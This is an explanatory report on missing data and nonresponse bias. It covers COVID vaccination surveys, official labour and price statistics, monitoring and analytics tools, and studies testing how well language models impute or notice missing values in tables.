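Both large surveys overestimated vaccination, and their margins of error were too small to reflect this. Delphi-Facebook's 95% confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a chart, and the Household Pulse's missed the CDC figure in almost every round. Axios-Ipsos's intervals contained it in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues used Meng's identity to calculate effective sample sizes. In April, Delphi-Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses were about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. By May, the Household Pulse's effective sample size was below 750, a reduction of over 99% from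 its nominal size.

A fairly modest imbalance can cause an error this large. Suppose 60% of adults had received a first dose and a survey reported 77%. If everyone answered truthfully, vaccinated adults would have been about 2.2 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to be in the weighted data. In the support-agent example, where the recorded success rate was 22 points too high, successes were 3.3 times as likely as failures to leave a record.

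Axios-Ipsos, the smallest survey, did best mainly because of how it found its respondents. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of nearly all US addresses, and lends tablets and internet access to people who have no internet at home. The Household Pulse could invite only the 81% or so of households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address, and Delphi-Facebook could invite only active Facebook users. The Axios-Ipsos sample therefore resembled the population before any weighting. Its weights increased the variance of its estimates by only 10% to 20%, while the Household Pulse's weights more than quadrupled the variance of its estimates.

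Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos round from March using only age and gender, roughly as Delphi-Facebook did. This increased the error by 1 percentage point, to 2 points. Delphi-Facebook's error at the time was 11 points, so better weighting variables explain only a small part of the difference between the surveys.

Weighting failed most clearly in the Household Pulse. Its weighted data matched the population on education, race and age, yet it still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Unless many respondents misreported their vaccination, vaccinated people must have been more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political views and rural living, which neither large survey weighted on, contributed to the error.

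However, two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined missed the CDC figure, so being small isn't enough to make a survey accurate. The comparison also has weaknesses. Axios-Ipsos worded its question differently, asking whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offering "I have" as one of the answers. The CDC's count may also be wrong, but if the true rate was about 60%, a 10% error in the count would be only 6 points.

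### Errors that change over time

A biased survey can get the trend wrong as well as the level. Both large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to double digits in May. Bradley and colleagues point out that the errors could grow even if nobody became more or less likely to respond.

Suppose half of all adults are keen on vaccines and are twice as likely as the rest to answer surveys, so they make up two-thirds of respondents. Before the vaccine is available, nobody has had it and the survey estimate is correct. Later, 90% of the keen half and 30% of the others are vaccinated. The true rate is 60%, but the survey estimate is 70%. A software metric can go wrong in the same way when a new release mostly affects users whose telemetry rarely arrives, even if the overall share of telemetry that arrives hasn't changed.

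Errors can also change direction. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, von Glasenapp (2025) compared German surveys with official vaccination records. Among adults under 60, seven of the eight surveys that began by June 2021 underestimated the vaccination rate, while 23 of the 26 later ones overestimated it. Correcting the later surveys by the error in the early ones would have made most of them less accurate. The median error across all 34 surveys was 9.8 percentage points, and 29 of them had confidence intervals that excluded the official figure.

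In the German results, weighting generally made the estimates more accurate. The best design for this age group was a random sample whose members could respond in more than one way, such as online or by post. Those surveys were off by about 4 points on average.

### Which corrections helped most

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, kept the respondents the same and changed only the weighting, whereas the vaccination surveys differed in many ways at once. Working at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, they collected over 30,000 interviews from three companies whose panels anyone could choose to join. They compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, on topics ranging from smoking to voting.

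The team tried raking, weighting by each person's estimated chance of taking part, and matching, alone and in combination. Matching starts with a small sample that resembles the population, pairs each member with the most similar respondent, and discards the rest. Each method used either basic demographics (age, sex, race, education and region) or those plus four political variables: party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

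Demographic weighting reduced the average error from 8.4 percentage points to 7.6, and adding the political variables reduced it by another 1.4 points. The best combination still left an average error of 6 points, so it removed only about 30% of the original error. Sophisticated methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points on average, so the choice of variables mattered several times as much as the choice of method.

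The political variables helped most with questions closely related to them. For measures of political engagement, such as voting, the average error was 22.3 points without weighting, 19.4 with demographic weighting and 10.6 when the weights also included the political variables. For questions about personal finance, adding the political variables made the results slightly worse. An agent that weights telemetry by country and app version because those columns are available may be doing the equivalent of demographic weighting. If poor connections cause both failed uploads and lost records, weighting by a server-side measure of connection quality would probably help more.

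Larger samples made almost no difference to the average error. With raking on all the variables, it was 6.3 points for both 2,000 and 8,000 interviews, while the average margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5.

Most survey questions have no benchmark. The choice of variables can matter just as much for these questions, but no one can check whether it made the estimate more accurate. For example, adding the political variables lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, from 51% to 46%.

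These results are a reason to choose weighting variables carefully. They are a poor argument for leaving the data unweighted, because an unweighted average gives every response equal weight, and in Mercer and colleagues' tests equal weights did worse on average than any of the alternatives. People may mistake a partial correction for a complete one, especially when the weighted sample matches the population on every variable in the table.

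### Response rates as a guide to bias

A survey's nonresponse bias depends on who responds as well as on the response rate, which people often use to judge surveys. *Against All Odds*, a paper on falling response rates, cites a 1988 formula for this bias by the statistician Jelke Bethlehem. Like Meng's identity, it divides a covariance by the share of people who respond, in this case the covariance between people's answers and their chances of responding. If the covariance is zero, so is the bias, however few people respond. Suppose 5% of workers are unemployed. If 25% of the employed and 25% of the unemployed respond to a survey, it will find 5% unemployment. A survey with an 80% response rate will find only 2.5% if 40% of the unemployed respond and 82% of the employed do.

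Groves and Peytcheva's 2008 meta-analysis of 59 studies that could measure nonresponse bias found that the nonresponse rate was a poor predictor of the bias's size. According to the formula, a better predictor is how strongly the answer is related to the chance of responding, which can vary widely between questions in the same survey. In Mercer and colleagues' unweighted data, the same people answered all the questions, but the errors were less than 2 points for home ownership and marital status and 32 points for voting in the 2014 election.

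Cornesse and Bosnjak's later meta-analysis of 69 papers found that surveys with higher response rates tend to have less bias. The two findings are compatible because the bias formula also includes the response rate. Halving the response rate doubles the bias if the covariance stays the same, but the size of the covariance can't be inferred from the response rate.

### Falling response rates in official surveys

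Statistical offices have had to act on this uncertainty as fewer people respond. City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation* reports that the response rate for the UK's Labour Force Survey, the main source of the country's unemployment figures, fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, but it doesn't define the rate. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped publishing estimates from the survey in October 2023 and resumed in February 2024. It also gave up the survey's status as accredited official statistics.

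The ONS then raised the payments to respondents, hired more interviewers, brought back face-to-face interviews and enlarged the sample. Responses, including imputed ones, rose from about 44,000 in the third quarter of 2023 to 80,000 in early 2026, close to the 84,000 of late 2019. The response rate has recovered less because the ONS now approaches more households. In early 2026, the ONS put it at 25.1% for Great Britain, excluding imputed cases. The unemployed and people in their twenties were especially likely to drop out between interviews.

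The ONS weights the Labour Force Survey by age, sex, location and housing tenure, and adjusts for how deprived each area is. It considered changing the weights again but decided to focus on a replacement survey instead. ONS argues that a more representative raw sample leaves less bias that weighting could fail to correct, which is also the lesson of the vaccination surveys. It has been running the old and new surveys side by side to compare them, according to *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) from OSR, the UK statistics regulator. ONS plans to make the new survey the headline measure in 2027 (*Firmer footing*, 2026).

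Because it was running two surveys at once, the ONS mistakenly assigned too few staff to the old survey's telephone interviews in May 2026, and responses fell for more than five weeks. The row count did not reveal the drop, since the data set for March to May still had its usual 80,000 or so rows. The ONS can carry forward the previous answers of a household that misses an interview, and these imputed rows had replaced the missing ones.

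The effect seems to have been small. When ONS removed about 4,000 randomly chosen cases of the kind affected and reweighted the rest, the estimated unemployment rate fell from 4.87% to 4.76%. This test assumes the affected households were similar to the others. Simulations on earlier data found slightly larger effects on average working hours, perhaps because the carried-forward answers came from a period with fewer holidays.

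The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), whose response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026). It reached 64% in November 2025, after a government shutdown, a rate that Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* describes as the lowest in recent history. The response rate for the monthly survey of employers also fell, from 62% in 2015 to 42% in 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

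The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) that each CPS respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago, and that fewer than 50 responses could move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. In 2025, BLS relaxed its precision target, so the survey now only has to detect monthly changes of 0.3 points instead of 0.2. BLS also wants to let people respond online, but they may answer differently on a screen than to an interviewer. To measure any difference, it proposes running a parallel survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months before changing the official one.

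The precision lost to nonresponse is easy to calculate, but finding bias takes outside data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2024) checks for bias in the annual income questions of the Current Population Survey. Researchers matched sampled addresses to tax records, census data and another large survey to learn about households that hadn't responded. They used this information to build better weights, then compared the resulting estimates with the official figures.

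For 2017 to 2019, the two sets of weights gave statistically indistinguishable figures for median income and poverty, so the usual correction was good enough. Since 2020, the official figures have been about 2% to 3% too high for income and 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points too low for poverty, because low-income households became less likely to respond in ways the usual weights didn't capture. The alternative figures are also estimates, and would miss any difference that the linked records don't show.

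Nonresponse seems to have biased the unemployment rate less. *Incorporating Administrative Data in Survey Weights* (Eggleston, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) used a similar approach and found that any nonresponse bias in the rate was about as large as its usual margin of error.

### How far the comparison with telemetry goes

Survey researchers usually start with a sampling frame, a list of the people or addresses they could select. They know whom they asked, and often why they got no answer. In early 2026, for example, 45% of eligible British households refused the Labour Force Survey outright and interviewers failed to contact another 13%. An event log has no such list unless a server keeps one separately.

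Surveys also have a census to weight to. A company may not, but if its server logs the device and app version of every session, it can have better totals for weighting than a survey does. The ONS, for example, has to project its population estimates forward from 2022. Mercer and colleagues had no single source that covered all their variables, so they built an artificial population by imputing political characteristics into census data.

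Telemetry and surveys also lose data for different reasons. A crash can destroy the record of the session it ends, whereas a vaccination doesn't stop anyone from answering a survey. Weighting by device or version may do little to correct for records lost this way. But engineers can reproduce a crash and fix the code that loses the record, as Skype's engineers did. The ONS can only try to persuade people to respond, and its changes can take 15 months to work through the survey fully.

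Telemetry also has fewer problems with false answers. Some of the error in the vaccination surveys may have come from people misremembering or lying. An app that records the length of an upload doesn't have that source of error, although it can store a false zero.

A company that does know one true total can use it to correct its metrics or to test them, but not both. Since June 2021, the AP-NORC survey panel has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's vaccination count. Its vaccination figure now matches the CDC's by design, so it can no longer be used to check whether the panel is biased. Similarly, if the support company knows from its billing system how many sessions ended in a refund, it can weight its records to match that number. Its other metrics may improve, but it will need a different known total to test them.

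## Imputed and extrapolated figures that could later be checked

In October 2025, BLS had to reuse old data for nearly every price in the consumer price index (CPI), the main measure of US inflation, much as the ONS does when a household misses an interview. BLS surveyed some of the same homes again six months later, so the error caused by the reused figures can be estimated.

### The US consumer price index for October 2025

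A government shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) from collecting prices between 1 October and 12 November 2025. BLS later obtained most of the non-survey data, but it didn't try to collect October's survey prices in November. According to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, BLS normally estimates a missing price from the price changes of similar items in the same month, and reuses the last known price only if there are none. It had no survey prices for October, so it reused the last known price for all of them.

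For most goods and services, BLS copied September's price into October. It then compared November's prices with these copies, so two months of price changes appeared in November and the index caught up with actual prices.

Rents took longer to correct. BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each one twice a year, six months apart. Each month, it adjusts the rent index by the sixth root of the six-month change in that month's panel, so a 1.8% rise over six months adds about 0.3%. BLS had last surveyed the October panel in April, and it copied those rents into October, which left the index unchanged. It couldn't recover the missing change from November's panel, which contained different homes, so the index stayed too low until BLS surveyed the October panel again in April 2026. BLS uses the same panels to calculate owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners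 would pay to rent their own homes. The two rent indexes make up about a third of the CPI.

BLS knew that rents had probably risen in October. It warned that reusing old prices may understate inflation when prices are rising. But changing the method at the last minute could have looked like manipulation, and would have required a public comment period and new software.

In *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI* (2026), Bowman and Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics recalculated the index with other ways of filling the gap. The last column of this table follows from their index values:

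| Method for October's rents | Rent change, October 2025 | 12-month rent inflation, November 2025 | Rent change, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse April's rents (published) | 0% | 2.96% | +0.49% |
| Copy November's change | +0.24% | 3.21% | +0.26% |
| Average September's and November's changes | +0.26% | 3.23% | +0.23% |
| Use the panel's average change since 2021 | +0.44% | 3.41% | +0.05% |
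| Draw rises and falls from each home's history, allowing for ageing | +0.53% | 3.50% | −0.04% |

From October to March, published 12-month inflation was 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points lower than under the alternatives for rent, and 0.28 to 0.61 points lower for owners' equivalent rent. In April, all the versions converged again.

This doesn't show that any of the methods was accurate, because they had to agree in April. If the panel's average rent was A in April 2025, O in October and B the next April, the two surveys together multiply the index by:

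(O/A)^(1/6) × (B/O)^(1/6) = (B/A)^(1/6)

Whatever value BLS had used for O would have cancelled out, apart from small effects such as changes in the sample.

The April survey gives some indirect evidence about October. The other five panels showed monthly rises of between 0.10% and 0.32% from November to March. The first two alternatives imply a rise of about 0.25% in April, which fits that pattern. The last two imply that the panel's rents rose quickly until October and then fell or hardly changed. Those two alternatives relied on data from 2021 onwards, which included years of much faster rent inflation. Nobody collected October's rents, so the true figure remains unknown.

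### How the missing rents affected inflation

Economist Joel Prakken estimated in *On May 12, Don’t Forget the Correction of Understated Shelter Costs* (Haver Analytics, 2026) that the gap made both the overall index and its 12-month change about 0.1% too low. Multiplying Bowman and Brown's ranges by the weights of the two rent indexes gives 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2025) release for November put 12-month inflation at 2.7%, down from 3.0% in September. If the lower estimates are right, the missing rents account for about a third of that fall. November's data collection also started late, on the 14th. In *November CPI comes in a lot cooler*, the blogger econjared suggested that this might have given too much weight to Black Friday sales.

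The correction then made inflation appear to speed up. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) release for April, rent and owners' equivalent rent each rose 0.5% in a month, and monthly core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 0.4% after two months at 0.2%. Haver Analytics (2026) attributed about 0.1 percentage points of April's core figure to the catch-up.

The level of the index has been right since April 2026, but BLS treats this index as final once published, so the values for November 2025 to March 2026 are still about 0.1% too low. The 12-month inflation rates calculated from those months will therefore be about 0.1 percentage points too high, reversing the direction of the original error. The first affected rate, for November 2026, is due on 10 December.

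### Four organisations, one missing number

BLS never published an overall index for October 2025. Its tables and data service show a dash with a footnote about the shutdown. Others who needed a number for that month chose different ones.

The US Treasury pays interest on some bonds according to the CPI. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* set October's index at 325.604 for this purpose, and Treasury will keep that number even if BLS later reports another. Treasury extrapolated it from September's index of 324.800, which TreasuryDirect's *Ref CPI and Index Ratios for December 2025* (2025) lists beside it, by adding one month of inflation at the previous year's rate. November's index turned out to be only 324.122. Adding back 0.2% for the missing rents would raise it to about 324.8, still well below Treasury's figure for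 October. October's index could have been higher than both September's and November's, but the trend may have been a poor guide.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces another measure of US inflation, averaged September's and November's indexes instead, according to WKZO, a Michigan radio station. BLS used the geometric mean of the two indexes, but only as an input to its seasonal adjustment. The Cleveland Fed's *Methodological Approach to Interpolating Missing October 2025 CPI Data* (2025) gave October and November equal monthly changes in the bank's measures of underlying inflation, which keeps the two-month total correct. Unlike Treasury's method, these couldn't be used until November's data was available.

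The choice still matters a year later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) release for October 2026 gives an index of 337.511 but no 12-month inflation rate, because there is nothing to compare it with. An analyst who fills the gap gets a different rate from each substitute:

| Substitute for October 2025 | Index | Inflation to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's number | 325.604 | 3.7% |
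| September's index | 324.800 | 3.9% |
| Average of September and November | 324.461 | 4.0% |

An agent can get the 3.9% without intending to fill in the missing value. If its code drops the row with the dash and then counts back 12 rows from October 2026, it reaches September 2025, and the agent would report 13 months of inflation as a 12-month rate.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had more time to deal with another gap from the same shutdown. The Census Bureau couldn't collect household spending data for October and November, which BLS needs for later CPI weights. *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys* describes how BLS simulated several methods, consulted two expert panels in public and chose to adjust the survey weights. One panel noted that highly seasonal goods such as turkeys might need a more sophisticated method. Giving more weight to records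 from other months could miss Thanksgiving purchases.

### Extrapolation in Prometheus

Monitoring software routinely fills gaps in its data, usually without marking the filled values. Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, reads counters at regular intervals. A counter is a running total, such as the number of requests a program has handled since it started. If Prometheus misses a few readings while the program keeps running, the next reading still includes everything counted in the meantime.

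The difficulty comes when someone asks how much a counter rose in a particular minute. Readings every 15 seconds might fall at 5, 20, 35 and 50 seconds past the minute, so they cover only 45 seconds. The `increase` function takes the rise between the first and last readings and normally extends it to the edges of the window:

estimated increase = observed rise × window length / time between first and last readings

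In the forum post *Prometheus increase result problem*, a counter rose by exactly 200, from 913,028,805 to 913,029,005, but `increase` returned 266.666 (200 × 60/45) for a one-minute window. Over five minutes, the result was close to 200 because the readings covered nearly the whole window.

PromLabs' *How Exactly Does PromQL Calculate Rates?* (2021) explains that Prometheus is designed to be right on average. Suppose all 200 requests arrive at one random moment. They have a 75% chance of arriving between the first and last readings of a minute, in which case the `increase` function returns 267. Otherwise they arrive between the last reading of one minute and the first of the next, and it returns 0 for both minutes. The average is 0.75 × 267, or about 200. This works only if the timing of the requests is unrelated to the timing of the readings. A job that runs at the start of every minute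 could break that assumption, and the function would then be wrong in the same direction every time.

A fractional count such as 266.666 requests is a useful warning that the figure is an estimate, since a program can't handle part of a request. Rounding it to 267 would remove the only visible sign of this. Prometheus' *Query functions* says that `delta`, a related function for values that can go down as well as up, can also return fractions.

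Extrapolation can also hide a larger error. In *Unexpected results with increase() function for Counter Metric in Grafana/Prometheus*, a user made three requests to each of two servers in an hour, and `increase()` returned 2.00276 and 1.00138. Both are whole multiples of 1.00138, so the readings must have risen by only two and one. The other three requests probably happened before the first reading in the window. The function added 0.14% to account for the seconds outside the readings but missed half of the requests.

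Prometheus returns no result for a counter with fewer than two readings in the window. A program that starts, fails a hundred requests and crashes within 15 seconds may therefore be missing from a total that an agent reports for all programs. Prometheus also doesn't extrapolate all the way to the window's edges when the readings lie too far from them, according to a post in the discussion *looks like rate/irate/delta/increase are not calculating consistent*. An agent that needs an exact count can compare the raw counter readings if the program hasn't restarted between them.

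### Modelled visitors in Google Analytics

Google Analytics measures website traffic, but some visitors refuse tracking. With a feature called consent mode, a site can still send Google a "cookieless ping" for each of these visitors' events. According to Google's *Consent mode on websites and mobile apps*, the pings can include details such as the browser and screen resolution, but Google sets no cookie to link one visit to the next. The event is therefore stored without the field that would identify the visitor.

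Google's *[GA4] Behavioral modeling for consent mode* points out that 10 page views from visitors who declined tracking could come from 10 people or from one. Google estimates the number of people using a machine-learning model trained on data from visitors to the same site who accepted tracking.

The estimated number of visitors depends on how many pages each person who refuses tracking is assumed to view. In a simplified example, suppose 6,000 people accept tracking and view five pages each, and people who refuse view 20,000 pages in total. If they also view five pages each, there are 4,000 of them and the site has 10,000 visitors. If they view only two pages each, there are 10,000 of them and the site has 16,000 visitors. The page views alone are compatible with any total from 6,001 to 26,000. Google's model can adjust for observable differences, such as device type, but it still relies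 on the data being missing at random (MAR) given those differences. People who refuse tracking may use a site differently in ways that the pings don't show.

PPC Land's *Google introduces Behavioral Modeling in Google Analytics* lists what a site needs to use the feature. The site must collect at least 1,000 events a day, for at least seven days, from people who refuse tracking. It must also have at least 1,000 daily users who accept tracking on at least seven of the previous 28 days, and consent mode must be active on every page. These thresholds give the model enough examples to learn from, but meeting them doesn't show whether the two groups behave alike. Google could hide the identifiers of some people who accepted and check how well a model estimates how many there are, but this would measure its accuracy only for people who accept.

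Optimize Smart, a consultant's blog, explains that a figure can include modelled visitors only if the site uses the "Blended" reporting identity. Even then, PPC Land reports, modelling doesn't cover real-time reports, segments or exported data. In the example, an agent that counts identifiers in the exported data would find 6,000 visitors, while a manager looking at a standard report could see 10,000, though neither made a calculation error.

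Modelling can create false trends. If a site first qualifies for modelling in June, its reported visitors could rise from 6,000 to 10,000 without anyone new visiting it.

### Language models that fill in tables

An agent could also ask a language model to guess the missing values. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* by deleting values from complete tables and comparing each guess with the original. They compared five language models with six other methods, including MICE (the chained-equations method) and missForest, which uses decision trees. They deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the values under each of the three missingness mechanisms. The language models received up to 40 rows and 10 columns at a time.

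Twenty of the tables were public data sets, on subjects such as heart disease and credit approval. The researchers asked Google's Gemini to suggest them, so that the models would probably have encountered them in training. They generated the other nine artificially. The measure of accuracy was the root-mean-square error divided by the column's range, so 0.2 means a typical error of a fifth of the distance between the lowest and highest values. For the public tables, the figures below are averages over the three deletion rates:

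| Method | Public, MCAR | Public, MAR | Public, MNAR | Artificial, MCAR | Artificial, MAR | Artificial, MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.215 | 0.322 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.422 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.358 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.433 |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.447 | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.429 |
| missForest | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.437 | 0.188 | 0.224 | 0.425 |

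The two best language models beat both traditional methods on the public tables. On the artificial tables, MICE did better than either model when data were missing completely at random (MCAR) or missing at random (MAR), and all four methods performed about equally poorly when data were missing not at random (MNAR).

Memorisation could explain much of this. One of the public tables, Iris, contains measurements of 150 flowers and appears in many programming tutorials. A model that has memorised the table can recall a deleted measurement instead of estimating it. The MNAR results support this explanation, because the language models had a clear advantage on the public tables and none on the artificial ones. In those tests, the researchers mostly deleted high values, so estimates based on the remaining data tend to be too low. Recalling the original values avoids that bias.

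There are other possible explanations. A model may know what blood pressure readings usually look like without remembering any particular patient, and that knowledge would also help on new data. It would not help on the artificial tables, which had no real-world meaning. Three of those tables also had names that suggest repeated columns, which would let MICE recover a missing value from its copy. And no language model beat the best traditional method on the Wisconsin breast cancer table, even though the models had probably seen that well-known public data set too. Mangussi and colleagues think the table's many columns were the problem, because the models received it in separate pieces.

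The paper's conclusion extends the poor results to private data, but the experiments didn't include any. A company's upload records would fall between the two kinds of table, because the model couldn't have memorised them but might be able to interpret a column name such as "duration in seconds". To measure the model's accuracy, the company would have to delete some of its own known values and test the model on those. The test still wouldn't show how well the model estimates values that are missing for a different reason.

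The paper's hallucination figures also need care. They measure how often a model failed three times to return a usable table, for example because it had the wrong number of columns. The researchers then filled the gaps with averages. This happened 14.94% of the time on the artificial tables for GPT-4.1 Nano, 1.85% for Mistral's Devstral 2, and never for the other three models. However, a made-up number in the right format counted as a success. Claude and Gemini scored 0%, yet their typical errors on the same tables were over 20% of the range. A plausible wrong value is worse than a broken table for someone who reads only the finished metric, because a broken table at least shows that something failed.

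An average can be wrong even when the error in each imputed value is small. If a method estimates each missing duration 10 seconds too low, the average of those estimates is also 10 seconds too low, whereas larger errors in both directions can cancel out. A single completed table also doesn't show the uncertainty that multiple imputation is meant to preserve.

In early trials, some models described running a standard imputation method instead of guessing the values, and the researchers added instructions that forbade running code. An agent that is able to run code could use MICE, which was also the fastest method tested.

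The highest deletion rate in these experiments was 20%, far below the 88% of outcomes missing in the support-agent example. Every row also still existed, with most of its fields intact, so a model could use a patient's age and cholesterol to guess their blood pressure. A language model filling in for events that were lost entirely would have to invent the events as well as their values, and the experiments did not test how well it could do this.

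## Controlled experiments: whether language models notice missing data

In the imputation tests, the language models were prompted to fill in missing values. An agent computing an average usually gets no such instruction, so it has to notice the gaps itself. Researchers can measure how often models notice gaps by creating them deliberately, because they then know what is missing and what the right answer is.

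### Empty cells in tables

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, used 53 tasks, each a question about a real table on a subject such as education or health. Experts wrote programs that plant one of five kinds of fault in a table:

- missing values
- obviously wrong values, such as −1 or "TEST"
- implausible outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" and "22 pounds"
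- contradictions, such as a trip that ends before it starts

Varying the fault and the size of the table gave 2,980 pairs of a table and a question, including some tables without faults.

Every faulty table has a repaired version, and the correct answer is the one that the repaired table gives. If other columns determine a missing value, as height and weight determine body mass index, the repair fills it in. Otherwise it removes the row. Here are three taxi rides adapted from the paper:

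| Ride | Miles | Fare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | $18.50 |
| 2 | (empty) | $25.00 |
| 3 | 7.0 | $28.75 |

Suppose the question is how much passengers paid per mile. The distance for ride 2 is missing, so code that divides total fares by total miles includes that ride's fare but not its miles, and returns $5.87. Removing ride 2 gives $3.84, which would be the correct answer under the benchmark's rules. The missing distance was originally 8.2 miles, so the true figure was $3.52.

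The main comparison used 313 tables of about 8,000 tokens each. Some runs let the model execute Python code, and others made it work from the text alone. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, with the other four kinds of fault averaged together:

| Model | No code: clean | No code: missing values | No code: other faults | Code: clean | Code: missing values | Code: other faults |
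|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 98 | 38 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34 | 23 | 27 | 85 | 40 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 51 | 51 | 85 | 74 | 59 |
| o4-mini | 83 | 49 | 55 | 100 | 51 | 65 |

Using code, o4-mini answered every question correctly on clean tables but only about half when values were missing, so arithmetic was not the problem. The prompt had warned the models about all five kinds of fault, so an agent without that warning might do worse.

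Three of these models did worse on missing values than they did on average on the other faults, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Each missing-value score comes from only 53 tables, so small differences mean little.

Gu and colleagues noticed that models with code often applied a generic routine, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. Dropping rows gives the right answer only when that is the correct repair. Across the different kinds of fault, DeepSeek-R1 with code was right 67% of the time when the correct repair was to remove rows, but only 31% of the time when the repair required working out a value from other cells.

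A test of table size used ten of the tasks, with tables of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Without code, accuracy fell almost to zero at the largest size. For a given number of tokens, long narrow tables were harder than short wide ones, because the models tended to work through them row by row. With code, size made little difference. These results combine all the kinds of fault, so they don't show whether missing values become harder to handle in larger tables. The tables were also small enough to fit in the prompt, whereas an agent querying millions of telemetry records sees only the rows or totals it asks for.

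The benchmark is easier than real telemetry in two ways. Its planted faults affect at most 10% of rows, whereas 88% of the outcomes were missing in the support-agent example. Each faulty table also has a single correct repair, but an analyst working with real telemetry may have several reasonable options that give different results.

The score also doesn't depend on whether the model reports the gap. An agent gets full marks if it silently drops ride 2 and answers $3.84, but none if it reports a range because the distance is unknown.

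### Finding an error and handling it

In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models (GPT-5 Mini, Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5) on tables from the same benchmark. They first asked the models to list every row with an error that could affect the answer, and varied only the position of those rows.

The order of the rows affected the results, although it shouldn't have. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all the faulty rows 44% of the time when they were near the top of the table and 61% of the time when they were near the bottom. Qwen Plus rose from 61% to 73% and MiniMax-M2.5 from 48% to 59%. All three also did worse when the faulty rows were spread out. Missing telemetry can be scattered across a table in the same way, although an agent that can run code can find every null in a column with one command.

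Zhang and colleagues then marked every relevant error in 154 tables and told the models to correct each marked value or exclude its row. This made little difference to their accuracy. When the researchers repaired the tables instead, the models with code scored 39 to 59 percentage points higher than with the marked tables.

Much of the model's difficulty therefore lies in deciding what to do about an error after it has been located. Some of the gap may come from reasonable repairs that differed from the one the human reviewers chose. Either way, warning an agent that a column contains nulls may not be enough to make its metric correct.

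### Lines removed from a document

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether models can find what is missing. It gives models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asks them to list the missing lines. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests.

The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. It is 100% only if the model lists every missing line and nothing else:

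| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |

A short program that compares the two versions would get nearly everything right, so an agent that can run code doesn't need to compare them by reading.

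These scores are from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. They can also depend on the prompt. In a further test, moving the instructions from before the documents to after them lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems from 78.8% to 66.1%. Fu and colleagues caution that a model that solved their benchmark might still miss omissions elsewhere, because the benchmark provides the original for comparison.

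Models did much better at finding added text than missing text. The researchers inserted lines from a Harry Potter data set into the poems and pull requests and tested three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick). The models scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests, compared with averages of 45.5% and 32% on omissions. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since lines from Harry Potter stand out in computer code. Adding lines from similar poems or pull requests would have been a fairer test.

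Fu and colleagues also varied the share of lines removed, up to about half, and found that models tended to score lower when fewer lines were missing. They suggest that when many lines are missing, some of them are adjacent, so the model can copy out a whole passage without interruption.

The scoring could also produce this pattern. Suppose a model always finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists 10 others as missing. Its F1 score is 84% if 100 lines are missing but only 57% if 10 are.

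### The effect of a visible marker

The models did better when the researchers replaced each removed line with a marker reading "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of underscores also helped, but less.

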